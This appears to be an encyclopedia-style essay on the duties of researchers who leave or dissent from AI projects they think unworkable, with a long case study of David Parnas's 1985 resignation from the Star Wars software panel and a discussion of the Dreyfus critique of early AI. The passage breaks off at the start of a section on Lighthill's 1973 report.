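# The duties of researchers who leave an AI project they believe cannot work, and the pressures that keep others in it

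## What are exit, dissent and whistleblowing, and when is an AI project "unworkable"?

Engineers and scientists who build artificial intelligence sometimes come to believe that their project cannot deliver what its leaders promise, or that nobody can make the result safe. Some stay and argue. Others leave, and a few of those explain why in public. Economists, management researchers, lawyers and philosophers have written about these choices. Engineers have argued over them since at least 1985, when the software engineer David Parnas resigned from a US panel on software for missile defence. In AI, the issue drew wide attention in 2024, when current and former employees of frontier AI companies (the firms that develop the most capable general-purpose models) signed an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025)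 takes up the letter in its discussion of whistleblowers.

Contracts, statutes and moral theories treat a researcher who leaves without comment differently from one who gives documents to a regulator. The phrase "it won't work" is also imprecise, and can refer to anything from a wasted budget to a danger to people outside the project.

### Exit, voice and loyalty

Much of the vocabulary comes from the economist Albert Hirschman's 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, which asked how a declining firm or other organisation finds out that something is wrong and recovers. Unhappy customers or members can leave, which Hirschman called exit, or complain and try to change things, which he called voice. Loyalty, an attachment to the organisation, holds people back from leaving and so gives voice time to work.

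The option to leave can weaken voice. When leaving is easy, few people bother to argue, and the first to leave are often those who care most about quality and would have argued hardest. If the most worried safety researchers at an AI company resign, the remaining staff may object less even though nothing has improved. But the option to leave can also strengthen voice, because a manager has more reason to listen to a hard-to-replace engineer who might leave than to one who never will.

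*Taking Voice Seriously*, a later political-science article on Hirschman's legacy, argues that leaders respond when members can leave easily, and also when members cannot leave at all, because trapped people organise and tell their leaders where they have gone too far. It argues that leaders respond less when leaving is possible but constrained. The article is about public services and voucher schemes, so applying its argument to employment is an extension, though a natural one.

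Hirschman soon decided that he had understated the importance of voice. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, an essay first published in 1974 that shares its main title with the book, Hirschman (1980) observed that people switch brands when a food starts to taste worse but protest when it threatens their health. Some people find protest itself rewarding when the public interest is at stake. Others hang back, and Hirschman thought that much apparent apathy was really strong interest combined with the hope that someone else would make the effort. Both reactions are easy to imagine in a laboratory where many people share a worry that nobody has yet raised.

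His other example was day care for small children, a service that people demanded before anyone knew how to provide it well. Producers in such a field need instruction themselves, and complaints give them detail, in contrast to "the bareness and blankness of silent exit". AI research is surely a field of this kind. Hirschman added that suppliers may not even notice discontent if dissatisfied customers move among equally poor suppliers, each of which gains customers as fast as it loses them. The discontent of researchers who move from one frontier AI company to the next could go unnoticed in the same way, because each company would hire doubters as it lost them.

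The scheme fits employees imperfectly, because Hirschman built it around customers and members. Unlike a customer, who withdraws money by leaving, a researcher who leaves stops helping to make the thing she objects to, and she may care about that even if her departure fixes nothing. Hirschman came close to describing this motive when he discussed universities that held shares in companies they disapproved of. He quoted *The Ethical Investor*, a 1971 book that grew out of debates at Yale, which warned that selling such shares tends to "involve one in illusions about moral purity" and accepted a sale only after other attempts to correct a serious wrong had failed. It is much less clear whether trying other remedies first suits a person's own labour as well as it suits a share portfolio.

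### From silent exit to whistleblowing

At an invented company, an AI system listens to emergency calls and decides which ambulances leave first. One engineer concludes that the system will never tell a heart attack from a panic attack, accepts a job elsewhere and tells everyone that she wanted a change. This is silent exit, because her managers don't learn why she left. A colleague with the same doubts resigns and posts a letter giving his reasons, without revealing any internal data. This is public resignation, which combines exit with voice. The team's statistician stays and dissents internally, by writing a memo to the head of research and asking the board to postpone the launch. Then the test lead discovers that a manager deleted failed trials from a report to the health regulator, and sends the regulator the originals. This is whistleblowing, and would be even if she had already resigned.

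The standard definition of whistleblowing supports that last point. In *Organizational Dissidence* (1985), Near and Miceli defined it as present or former members of an organisation disclosing "illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices" under their employer's control to someone who may be able to act on them. They added that the whistleblower lacks the authority to stop the practice. They treated whistleblowing as a form of voice, distinct from suggestions for improving legitimate practices.

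A researcher who tells the board that a project is hopeless is a dissenter, even if she turns out to be right, because a company may legitimately bet on a method that half its staff consider a dead end. She comes closer to whistleblowing if she discloses that the company is knowingly selling worthless results from that method. The line is not quite fixed, though. Near and Miceli cited a definition from the US Merit Systems Protection Board, which oversees the federal civil service, that also covers "wasteful activities". Under that definition, a hopeless project could qualify because of its cost alone.

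Scholars also disagree about whether a report that stays inside the organisation counts as whistleblowing. Some reserve the word for disclosures to outsiders. Near and Miceli included both, partly because nobody had yet shown that the two processes differ. The research group Ethical Systems, in *Internal Reporting*, prefers to call reports made inside the organisation "internal reporting". It argues that when managers punish or discourage these reports, bad practices tend to grow until somebody goes to the press or a government agency. Under a narrower definition, quoted in *Blowing Whistles on Transnational Social Media*, whistleblowing means releasing non-public information outside normal channels as a moral protest. The engineer who posted his letter would not be a whistleblower under this definition, because he revealed no non-public information.

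Whether an objection is labelled dissent or whistleblowing can have legal consequences. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) considers a government-led effort to build artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Some US agencies already have formal channels for dissent, but the paper reports that the US Office of Special Counsel calls it "untested" whether whistleblower laws protect people who use those channels.

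Near and Miceli divided the whistleblowing process into four decisions. The observer decides whether the activity is wrongful, and then whether to report it. The organisation decides whether to stop the activity, and whether to punish the person who reported it. The cycle can start again if the observer reports to someone new. The decision to report seems to depend largely on whether reporting would do any good. In a Merit Systems Protection Board survey of federal employees that Near and Miceli cited, about 80% of respondents named effectiveness as one of the two considerations that would matter most to them, while about 40% named protection from retaliation.

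Real cases often go through several rounds of reporting. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) found that over 90% of the whistleblowers in its sample were insiders, that only 13% reported anonymously, and that they tended to turn to more independent, external recipients over time. A sample of whistleblowers leaves out objectors whose managers listened the first time, so it cannot show how often internal dissent is enough.

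*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) surveyed machine-learning researchers and asked 306 of them about work on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. Of the 225 who opposed such work by others, 75% said they would actively avoid the project, 69% would raise their concern with a superior, 42% would resign or threaten to resign, and 34% would speak out publicly. The question was hypothetical, so respondents risked nothing by their answers. The item on resignation also combines leaving with threatening to leave, which Hirschman counts as voice. Avoiding the project, the most popular choice, doesn't fit well as either exit or voice, because the researcher stays with the employer and quietly works on something else.

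### Three meanings of "unworkable"

In the plainest sense, an AI project is unworkable when nobody can build the system with the chosen methods. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022) distinguishes between conceptual and practical impossibility. Some tasks, such as reading a person's criminal character from a photograph of their face, are conceptually impossible because there is nothing for the system to detect. Others are practically impossible because the target is real but the available data cannot reveal it. The paper places many predictive policing tools in this second group because of structural problems in how their data are collected. A task may be practically impossible for one group of developers but not for another, so an objection of this kind should specify the data, methods and budget, and it may no longer hold when any of them changes.

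In this first kind of failure, funders can lose their money and buyers can receive something that does not do what the seller claims. Sharma (2024), in *To Be, Or Not To Be?*, calls systems that can never perform their advertised task "Impossible AI", and points out that organisations deploy them anyway. He also cautions against "criti-hype", criticism that accepts a vendor's inflated claims in order to attack them. A departing researcher who warns that a crime-prediction tool will be all-seeing, when she has found that it performs no better than chance, helps to advertise it.

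A system may also be unworkable because nobody could ever show that it is reliable, even if someone built it and it functioned. To claim with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in 10,000 uses, testers need about 30,000 independent trials without a failure, because a system that failed exactly that often would still have about a 5% chance of passing them all. Those trials must also resemble real use, which may never be possible for a system meant for a rare emergency that no one can rehearse. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) similarly notes that representative tests of general-purpose AI are hard to design and that some faults appear only in real conditions, so even an informative evaluation may not support firm statements about whether a product works.

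The danger here is false reliance. People trust the system without tests that justify that trust, so they hand decisions to it or dismantle what they used before. This can happen even if nobody has lied. The ambulance system might perform well for two years and then fail on the night of a train crash, when the calls are unlike any in its training data and the experienced dispatchers are gone.

The remaining meaning is that a company can build the system but nobody knows how to make it safe. Much of the argument about frontier AI concerns this claim, particularly as it applies to alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. The stronger claim that nobody could ever make the system safe needs something like a proof. *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), a survey of theorems that bear on the field, lists results on alignment and on the uncontrollability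 of dynamical systems. It traces most of its theorems to a mismatch of size between two domains, as when a formal system has to cover more truths than it can prove. A theorem applies to a particular AI system only if that system meets its assumptions, which has to be shown separately. For a researcher who objects to a launch next year, it is enough that nobody will know by then how to control the system.

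Failure of this kind can harm people who never bought the product or agreed to the risk. It can also give rise to two kinds of objection at once. A feasibility objection holds that a project cannot achieve its stated goal, or cannot be shown to have achieved it. A safety objection holds that the project will endanger people if it continues or succeeds. If a company promises a system that is both powerful and safe, the objection that nobody knows how to make it safe is of both kinds. If the company had promised only a powerful system, the same objection would be about safety alone.

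The two objections need different rebuttals. A model that performs far better than last year's is good evidence against the view that the method would never work, but it doesn't answer someone who doubts that anyone can control the result, and it makes that problem more urgent.

### Shares, vesting and confidentiality

Frontier AI companies pay many of their researchers partly in shares that vest, meaning that employees come to own them gradually. Many vesting schedules begin with a cliff, a date before which the employee owns no shares. Usually, the first 25% of the grant vests after a year (Walker, 2025, *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees*). Suppose a company grants 4,800 shares over four years on those terms, with equal monthly portions after the cliff. An engineer who resigns in month eleven leaves with no shares, one who stays to month twelve owns 1,200, and each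 further month adds 100. OpenAI cut its cliff from twelve months to six in April 2025 and told staff that December that it was dropping the cliff, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025), citing a Wall Street Journal report based on unnamed sources.

Fortune's *Amid talent war OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction* (2025), also drawing on the Journal, put OpenAI's expected spending on stock-based pay at $6 billion for 2025. Without a cliff, a new recruit who loses faith in the project can leave early and keep some shares. Anyone who leaves partway through a schedule still gives up the unvested shares, which puts many researchers in the position that *Taking Voice Seriously* raises as a concern, where they are free to leave but only at a cost.

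Staff may also have signed a confidentiality agreement, which forbids them to disclose the employer's non-public information, usually even after they leave. A non-disparagement clause forbids even criticism that reveals no secret. The law professor Sonia Katyal, in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, counts Christopher Wylie among the first, and few, technology whistleblowers to risk liability for breaking a confidentiality agreement. Wylie had worked at the political data firm Cambridge Analytica and publicly described how it harvested millions of Facebook profiles.

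## Why did David Parnas leave the missile-defence software panel?

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan asked American scientists for a way to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The programme that followed, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), was soon nicknamed "Star Wars". Its planners wanted to destroy Soviet missiles in flight with a network of sensors and weapons, some of them in space. Computers would have to detect a launch, calculate where each missile was heading, tell warheads from decoys, aim the weapons and check which shots had hit, in an attack that might last only 30 minutes. The Pentagon office in charge hoped to spend $33 billion over six years on research and testing, according to the New York Times article *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible* (Mohr, 1985).

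### Two months on the panel

In May 1985 the SDI office invited David Parnas to join its Panel on Computing in Support of Battle Management. The members were to identify the computing problems that stood in the way of a missile defence and recommend research on them, for $1,000 a day. The panel had nine members according to Mohr, and ten according to the Los Angeles Times article *Doubting Consultant Quits 'Star Wars' Panel* (1985).

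Parnas, a professor at the University of Victoria in British Columbia, had no record of opposing weapons research. He was an American citizen with secret military clearances, had consulted for the US Navy since the early 1970s and had helped develop software for the A-7 fighter-bomber. In *Professor Parnas Strikes Back at the Star-Warriors*, an interview with Peace Magazine, Parnas (1987) recalled that the navy asked him to review a new computer design in 1971. He thought it inept, but he and scientists at the Naval Research Laboratory needed several years to convince senior officers that it was a waste of money, because contractors and civil servants expected it to advance their careers.

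This time he left quickly. After the panel's first meeting he spent two weeks writing papers about the problems of programming such a defence, and concluded that nobody was going to solve them. On 28 June he sent his resignation and eight short essays to Commander James Offutt, the office's deputy director for battle management. According to an extract from the letter in *STAR WARS TO OUR WARS* (2007), a journalist's repost of a 1985 interview for Time Out magazine, he wrote that he could not in good conscience accept more pay for "useless effort". He also wrote that scientists had a duty to answer Reagan's request by admitting that "we have no technological magic", and that the president and the public should know this.

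The New York Times reported the story two weeks later. Parnas then published the essays in American Scientist, and Communications of the ACM reprinted them that December (Parnas, 1985, *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*). He had dissented internally and resigned publicly within a few weeks, but it is less clear that he was a whistleblower. His essays relied on general experience with software and on a goal the president had announced on television, so they exposed no hidden wrongdoing. He would meet Near and Miceli's definition only if letting the public hope for something experts know to be unachievable counts as an illegitimate practice, as Parnas came to think it did.

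### Why nobody could trust the software

Parnas's argument starts with the difficulty of testing ordinary software. An engineer who has loaded a bridge with ten tonnes and with twenty can be fairly sure how it will behave under fifteen, because small changes in the load cause small changes in the structure. Engineers can't assume the same of a program, because one altered digit can send it down a path that nobody has examined. Testers can't check every possible state either. A program with just 100 on-off settings has about 10<sup>30</sup> of them, and a machine that checked a billion every second would need some 40 trillion years. Computer hardware mostly avoids this problem because it consists of many copies of small circuits, each of which engineers can test exhaustively.

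People nevertheless rely on software every day, and Parnas explained this by calling programming a trial-and-error craft. Companies release a program when testers are finding new faults slowly enough to satisfy management. Users then find more faults, and programmers fix them. People therefore come to trust a program largely by using it, and Parnas argued that they could never come to trust a missile defence this way.

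Parnas's first reason was that the software's specification depended on what an adversary would do. Software that directs weapons relies on assumptions about its targets to recognise them, decide how often to sample the sensors and filter out noise. The Soviet Union could change its decoys on the day of the attack. It could also destroy or jam part of the network, and nobody could predict which part would survive. Programmers couldn't work out a worst case to plan the computer's schedule around.

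The second reason was that nobody could test the system under realistic conditions. Crews test even minor changes to a military aircraft's software on the ground and then in flights that closely simulate battle, and faults still appear in combat. For SDI, Parnas told Time Out, "Realistic testing would require a series of nuclear wars."

Finally, a war of this kind would be over before anyone had found the first fault in the software, leaving no time for repairs. Parnas thought that software became reliable only through corrections made in the field. The armed forces flew programmers to navy ships by helicopter to fix software, and trucks that had carried computers in Vietnam had debugging notes on their walls.

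Parnas concluded that "we will never be able to believe, with any confidence, that we have succeeded". This is a claim about what anyone could know, and it would hold even if the finished system happened to work. He sometimes went further than his argument about testing establishes. He told the Los Angeles Times that he didn't believe anybody was going to build the system, and he wrote in his introduction to the essays that many computer scientists thought such systems could not be built.

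Bowyer (2002), in *"Star Wars" Revisited*, a guide to teaching the case to computing students, reduces Parnas's argument to the same three premises and notes that Parnas said the argument did not depend on the program's size. Bowyer suggests that the first premise might be enough, because nobody can tell whether they have written the right program if nobody knows what it has to do. That seems too strong, because the designers of a fighter jet also face an enemy who wants to fool them, yet air forces trust fighters after flying them many times and correcting the early failures. Missile defence differs because it lacks tests and time for repair. In Bowyer's comparison of six systems, including a chess program, a nuclear power plant and the space shuttle, only SDI has all the features that make design and testing hard, and the fighter comes closest.

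### Artificial intelligence and the other hoped-for remedies

Four of the essays deal with methods that might have rescued the project. In the one on artificial intelligence, Parnas first distinguished two meanings of the term. He used "AI-1" for using computers to solve problems that previously only human intelligence could solve, and "AI-2" for rule-based or heuristic programming, in which developers ask human experts for their rules of thumb and write them into a program. A speech recogniser that relies on probability theory is AI-1 but not AI-2, because it isn't designed to copy the way people say they understand speech.

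Parnas had seen outstanding AI-1 work, but he could find no common technique in it that would carry over to missile defence, because each program came from a close study of its own problem. He considered AI-2 dangerous because the rules that experts give turn out to be inconsistent, incomplete and inaccurate, and developers add another whenever they find a case that the old rules miss. For example, a program might treat every slowly tumbling object as a warhead. After a bad trial, its developers add an exception for cold objects, and after another, they add an exception to that exception. Eventually nobody can predict how the program will classify a new object.

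He also distrusted the demonstrations. When he examined one developer's claims closely, he found that the program performed spectacularly on a few obvious cases and that the developer had left the rest to future researchers. Supporters of expert systems, the best-known kind of rule-based program, always cited the same success, a program that configured VAX computers, but Parnas had read that it had become a maintenance nightmare. Missile defence also lacked experts whose rules a developer might copy, since nobody could reliably tell a warhead from a decoy in flight.

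Today's leading AI systems learn from data instead of following rules that experts dictate, so Parnas's verdict on AI-2 doesn't apply to them. But a system that learned to recognise decoys would still need examples of the decoys the enemy planned to use.

Parnas also doubted the other proposed remedies. He had been trying since 1977 to show that modern software-engineering methods would work on a navy program. The project was supposed to take two to four years and was still going in 1985. The methods reduced errors but did not remove the need for tests, and they worked best for people who had built a similar system before. Nobody had built one like the missile-defence system. "Automatic programming", in which a computer writes the program from a specification, and mathematical proof that a program is correct would both need a specification that people could trust. The proofs that Parnas had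 seen covered programs of well under 500 lines. He wrote that he was "not a modest man" but could not build the system even with unlimited resources, and that he did not expect 20 years of research to change that.

### Offutt's reply and the debate at MIT

Commander Offutt conceded to Mohr that it was "probably true" that current programming techniques would not be reliable, but said that his office had asked Parnas and the others to find new ones because SDI was a research programme. Other critics told the Los Angeles Times that Parnas had been too quick to judge a concept that nobody had fully developed.

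This is a reasonable answer to someone who gives up on a problem because today's methods fail. It is a weaker answer to Parnas, because the main obstacles he saw came from the conditions of missile defence. Even with better programming methods, designers could not know an enemy's decoys in advance or test the system in a real attack before it was needed.

Offutt said that computer simulation could provide a realistic programme of tests. Simulation can expose many faults, and any serious project would use it. But a long run of simulated attacks without a failure would justify confidence only about the kinds of attack that the simulator produces. An enemy would look for an attack that the simulator's designers left out rather than pick one at random from those it produces.

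Charles Seitz, a computer scientist at Caltech and a fellow member of the panel, told the Los Angeles Times in July 1985 that he was not convinced "it's either feasible or infeasible". Later that year, at a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) debate titled "Star Wars: Can the Computing Requirements Be Met?", he and Danny Cohen, the panel's chairman, argued for feasibility against Parnas and the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, a group that included critics of SDI, sponsored the debate.

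Seitz based his case on architecture, the way designers divide a system into parts and connect them. He quoted the conclusion in the panel's own report that feasibility depended much more on the choice of architecture than on software-engineering techniques. A hierarchy, in which local units handle their own sensors and weapons and pass summaries upwards, is well understood and divides the software into modules that programmers can write and check separately. Cohen pointed to the space shuttle as proof that large, complex software can work. Parnas replied that NASA can postpone a launch until the last second, whereas a president cannot ask Moscow to delay a war.

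Bowyer sums up the exchange as "We can't test it" against "We can build it", and thinks Parnas's technical argument survived. This summary is a little unfair to the panel, because the passage Seitz quoted also made the valid point that the ability to test and simulate the system depends on its architecture. If the parts are simple and nearly independent, testing them one by one reveals a good deal about the whole.

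The difficulty is that the layers may not fail independently. Suppose that 10,000 warheads have to pass three layers of defence, each of which alone would stop 90% of them. If the layers fail independently, about ten warheads get through. But if every warhead that fools the first layer also fools the other two, about 1,000 get through. The same decoy could deceive the sensors in every layer, and every station could contain the same programming error. Parnas had seen systems survive the failure of their parts only where engineers could predict the likely failures from experience, and where those failures were rare and independent. A good architecture makes independence more likely, but somebody still has to show that the parts would fail independently in an attack, and nobody can stage one to test this.

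### John McCarthy's objections

The sharpest replies, which survive as drafts in his files, came from John McCarthy, the Stanford computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence". In *Computing for SDI* (July 1985), he wrote that no law of computer science prevents even the most complex program from being reliable, including one that nobody can test under wartime conditions. He argued that engineers could test the program in simulations more demanding than the real world and prove parts of it correct, and that they already write code for emergencies too dangerous to stage.

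His best example was the software that AT&T installed when it moved the telephone network to electronic switching. He wrote that it worked when the company turned it on, although nobody had tested it from end to end. The July draft puts the software's length at about 10 million instructions, and an August draft, *Statement on SDI* (1985), puts it at close to 50 million lines.

This reply answers the argument about testing most directly, because it gives an example of a large system that deserved trust before anyone had tested it as a whole. The comparison fails because missile defence has to work against an enemy. Telephone callers do not study the network for weaknesses and then all strike in the same half-hour, and a company can repair a switching program while it is in service. McCarthy's point about emergencies has a similar limit. Engineers can write sound shutdown software for a reactor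 because they know the physics of the reactor, which is not an adversary.

McCarthy had a stronger argument about size. The chapter *Star Wars*, in a collection for computer scientists, quotes a spring 1985 report in the magazine *Science* that SDI might need 100 million lines of error-free code. Some critics treated such numbers as proof that the project would fail. McCarthy objected that nobody could know the length of a program for sensors and weapons that were still being researched. He was right, but his objection does not refute Parnas's argument, because the task would involve a hostile attacker, a short war and no rehearsal whatever devices the engineers chose.

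In December, in another draft, *Statement on SDI* (1985), McCarthy accused the critics of "wishful thinking", meaning that they too readily found scientific support for positions they held on other grounds. He added that software had caused far fewer failures in the space programme than hardware had, so there would be money and time to spare for software if SDI needed it. He admitted that this was an impression from newspapers and proposed a proper survey. The programs he had in mind had also gone through years of tests and corrections, so their record is weak evidence about software that must work without them.

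The charge that Parnas had political motives is weak, at least for 1985, when he had already spent more than a decade on navy work. His politics changed later, and by January 1987 he was telling Peace Magazine that he wanted no more contracts with the US military. He also said that SDI would provoke other countries into building more nuclear weapons, which is a safety objection. He described himself as one of the "voluntarily blind" whose eyes SDI had opened, so by his own account he reached the technical conclusion before his politics changed.

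McCarthy's July draft also contains what may be the strongest reply: "Perfection is not required in order to have a deterrent effect." This changes the purpose of the system so that it requires much less trust, though it does not show that anyone could trust the software. An enemy who thinks an imperfect defence might stop half his missiles has some reason not to launch them. But Reagan had offered to make the weapons obsolete, and Parnas (1986), in *Why We Would Never Trust the SDI Software*, argued that an untrustworthy defence would not allow the United States to abandon deterrence.

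Bowyer notices the same split at MIT. Parnas judged the software against Reagan's goal of making nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete", while Seitz judged it against a more modest line in the same speech, about a research programme to "begin" eliminating the threat. Parnas's argument is very strong against the first goal and much weaker against the second. A good part of the quarrel was about which goal the country was paying for.

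### "It will fund good research"

Parnas's last essay is about colleagues who told him, in several discussions, that they knew nobody could build the software but wanted the programme to continue because it might pay for good research. He observed in his letter to Offutt that many saw SDI as a "pot of gold" and as a puzzle that was fun to work on. In the 1987 interview, he said that scientists who knew the system Reagan described wasn't real had repeatedly told him, "but it is good for my laboratory". Old friends wrote to him that any way of getting more money for their research was legitimate. He thought that people who were otherwise thoughtful said these things without embarrassment because everyone around them took such views for granted.

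This argument has some merit, since better methods for writing reliable software would be useful whether or not anyone ever shot down a missile, and governments have often paid for basic science through military budgets. In reply, Parnas asked whether it was honest to take money that the public had offered in the hope of a real missile defence, though in 1985 he said he was no expert on moral questions and left this one open. He was much more definite that the money would buy little.

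Over nearly 20 years, Parnas had watched the Defense Department pay for long reports that nobody used and for almost identical projects that ran side by side. The officials who chose the projects mostly had no record as researchers or system builders, so they relied on advice from people they knew. He had seen contractors take approaches they considered unwise because their customers asked for them, while the customers took positions they didn't understand because they assumed the contractors believed in them. He concluded that if the research was good, a team of scientists and experienced engineers should choose and manage it openly, without the pretence of a missile defence.

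Parnas made the same complaint about his own panel. None of its members had built battle-management software, he wrote, and "All of its members stand to profit from continuation of the program." He did not say what each of them stood to gain, but the claim is plausible for academics who lived on research grants, and even the daily fee gave them a small interest in carrying on. This doesn't show that they were wrong, and being paid doesn't weaken Seitz's arguments, but the government could not learn much from the panel's optimism alone. Parnas is also the only source for the private agreement he reported, and he named nobody, so his reports establish that some experts thought this way but not how many.

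### The duties he drew

Parnas later described the episode as a matter of professional duty in an essay for German computer scientists, *Warum ich an SDI nicht mitarbeite* ("Why I do not work on SDI", 1987), and in *SDI: A Violation of Professional Responsibility* (1988). A Stanford University course page summarises his advice as three duties: professionals are responsible for their own actions, cannot ignore moral or ethical standards, and must make sure they are solving a real problem.

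The first duty rules out an excuse that Parnas often heard. He said in 1987 that the officers in the SDI office saw their job as getting more funds for SDI and left it to some higher authority to decide what was best for peace and security. In his view, experts who know that a project cannot work may not pass the question to their superiors, particularly when those superiors are relying on them for the answer. The second duty answers the question he left open in 1985, about taking public money for a promise one does not believe.

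The third explains why a partial success would not have satisfied him. SDI's sponsors had told him it would end the fear of nuclear weapons. A system that stopped many of the missiles might be fine engineering and satisfy its sponsors without reducing that fear.

None of these duties obviously requires anyone to resign. A member who stayed on the panel, refused to sign an optimistic report and told the public why could claim to have met them all. In his letter, Parnas also judged that further work by this particular panel would be useless, so he would be taking money for nothing. Someone who thought the panel might still listen could accept his principles and stay.

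When Parnas resigned, he expected to lose all his military contracts at once and was surprised that he did not. In 1987 Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility gave him its Norbert Wiener Award. He also had an income as a professor, and the panel had been part-time work. A scientist who resigned from a major SDI contractor in February 1987 to criticise the programme wrote in *Why I Walked Away From Star Wars and a Good Job*, published in The Scientist, that the decision had profoundly affected his family and career.

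### What became of the programme

The United States never built the defence Reagan had described. As the Cold War ended and both sides cut their arsenals, political support for SDI collapsed. The Clinton administration closed the programme in 1993, shifted the work to defence against shorter-range missiles and renamed the office, according to *Strategic Defense Initiative* (2019), an encyclopedia article.

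Some historians credit SDI with a different kind of success. John Lewis Gaddis of Yale wrote that it may have pushed the Soviet Union "over the edge" by prompting internal reform. The programme's first chief scientist, writing in the Potomac Institute's *It's Laboratory or Goodbye*, doubted this because in 1986 SDI had few if any technical accomplishments that could have set off an arms race, let alone a collapse. Even if Gaddis is right, that doesn't refute Parnas's argument, because a government can frighten a rival with a system that nobody could trust. It would show, though, that an unworkable project can still serve a purpose its engineers were never asked to judge.

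Missile defence continued on a much smaller scale. Planners in the 1980s had imagined tens of thousands of warheads and hundreds of thousands of decoys. Bowyer writes that by 2002 they were preparing for a handful of warheads from a hostile state, or for an accidental launch by Russia or China. He finds that most people feel a defence against such an attack might be possible, which is hard to reconcile with an argument that was supposed to hold in principle. He suggests that engineers can give a small system enough spare capacity to work despite some failures.

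Spare capacity may also ease the problem of the unknown enemy. If an attack consists of five warheads and fifty decoys, a defender with enough interceptors can fire at everything without knowing which is which. With 10,000 warheads and 200,000 decoys, the defender has to choose targets, and that choice depends on information the enemy controls. So a small system that worked would not refute what Parnas said about the large one.

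By then, no one had shown that the small system worked either. American forces had attempted 20 direct-hit interceptions in 15 years, and six had succeeded. None of the targets had made a real attempt to evade the interceptor or hide among decoys, and no test had used a full battle-management system. The engineer Nira Schwartz made allegations about one contractor's decoy-recognition software, and reviewers of those allegations found that the software worked properly, provided that the Pentagon was right about the enemy's warheads and decoys.

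Parnas correctly predicted that nobody would build the system, but this is weak evidence for his reasoning because the programme lost political support before anyone tried to build it. If the United States had finished it, only a full-scale nuclear attack would have tested the software realistically.

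## How sure must a researcher be that a project cannot work?

Parnas was about as sure as an engineer can be that nobody could ever trust missile-defence software. Few researchers who doubt an AI project have an argument as strong as his, and later work has often overturned confident judgements about AI, both hopeful and sceptical. How sure a researcher needs to be depends on what she means by "cannot work" and on what she plans to do about it.

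### Proofs, missing routes and missing plans

The strongest ground for believing that a project cannot work is a proof, or an argument that holds whatever methods the developers choose. Parnas's argument about testing is of this kind. Someone can answer such an argument by finding a false premise, showing that the project falls outside the argument's conditions, or doing what it rules out, but not just by making steady progress.

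More often, a researcher thinks that current methods won't reach the goal. She may have noticed that the error rate stops falling as the team adds data, or that every success depends on a simplification that wouldn't hold in real use. Her verdict is a forecast, and it would be wrong if more data or computing power got the current methods past the obstacle, or if somebody invented a better method. A forecast that the project will stall is hard to test unless she says which task it will stall on and gives a date.

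She may also object that nobody has a plan, as Evan Hubinger of the AI company Anthropic has said about aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). This is the easiest of these claims for an insider to be sure of, because it concerns what her colleagues have now. But it doesn't imply that the problem is insoluble. She can be almost certain that her company has no plan and still think it has an even chance of finding one. A written plan would answer this objection if people could tell when one of its steps had failed.

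### Hubert Dreyfus and the limits of computers

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, then at MIT, made the best-known early claim that AI was close to its limits. He made it in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965), a paper for the RAND Corporation, a Californian research institute. The paper began with predictions that Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, had made in 1957. Simon had said that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, prove an important new theorem and write music that critics valued. He had also expected most theories in psychology to take the form of computer programs.

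Dreyfus compared these promises with the results. A chess program by Simon and two colleagues had lost its last official game, in 1960, to a ten-year-old novice. The developer of a geometry program had predicted that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory by 1963, but they were not. Five US government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation without getting good translations. In each area, Dreyfus found that researchers had quickly solved easy problems, made bold forecasts, and then stalled.

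He thought the stall occurred because digital computers lacked three human abilities. People keep a vague awareness of their surroundings at the edge of attention, separate the essential parts of a problem from the incidental ones, and tolerate ambiguity. A chess master, for example, senses that one area of the board matters before counting out moves.

Dreyfus's moderate conclusion was that methods which worked on simple formal problems would not carry over to everyday language. He also drew an extreme conclusion, that "the boundary is near" and that intelligent machines would have to be something other than digital computers. He admitted that it is hard to convince anyone who insists on a proof of impossibility that research is misguided, and asked such readers to look at "the promises and the results" instead.

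Many AI researchers responded with scorn. Simon called the paper "garbage" and resented seeing RAND's name on it. Seymour Papert of MIT drafted a long reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, with a chapter headed "Liars?" on whether Simon had hidden the field's difficulties. Papert also arranged a chess match, which Dreyfus lost to an MIT program. Dreyfus recalled that colleagues in AI "dared not be seen having lunch with me". Joseph Weizenbaum, who later argued beside Parnas in the MIT debate on missile defence, made a point of eating with him.

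Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh conclude in *AI prediction case study 2* that Dreyfus was often right, and for the right reasons, but pushed his predictions too far. They also think that computer scientists had good reason to doubt him in 1965, since he had no expertise in their field, but that those scientists should at least have considered that he might be right and watched whether the cycle of excitement and stalling continued.

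The computer chess champion that Simon had predicted arrived in 1997, thirty years late. It won largely by searching through huge numbers of positions, a method that Dreyfus had expected to fail at chess. Progress in language and image recognition fits his criticism better, because the successful programs were neural networks, which learn from examples instead of hand-written rules. But those networks run on digital computers, and he had said that digital computers would not work. Wollowski (2024) judged in the course slides *Alchemy and AI* that neural networks outperformed humans in three of the four areas that Dreyfus had called stagnant, with problem solving as the exception.

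A later essay by Dreyfus and his brother Stuart described two schools of AI, one built on logic and problem solving and the other on statistics and learning. The 1965 paper described the first school's difficulties well but was a poor guide to what computers could do once the second school had enough data and computing power.

### Lighthill's report and Winograd's change of mind

The applied mathematician James Lighthill was an outsider too, but his verdict directly affected funding. In 1972 Britain's Science Research Council asked him for a personal review of AI. In his report, which the council published in 1973 alongside other scientists' views, he concluded that no part of the field had made the major impact its researchers had promised.

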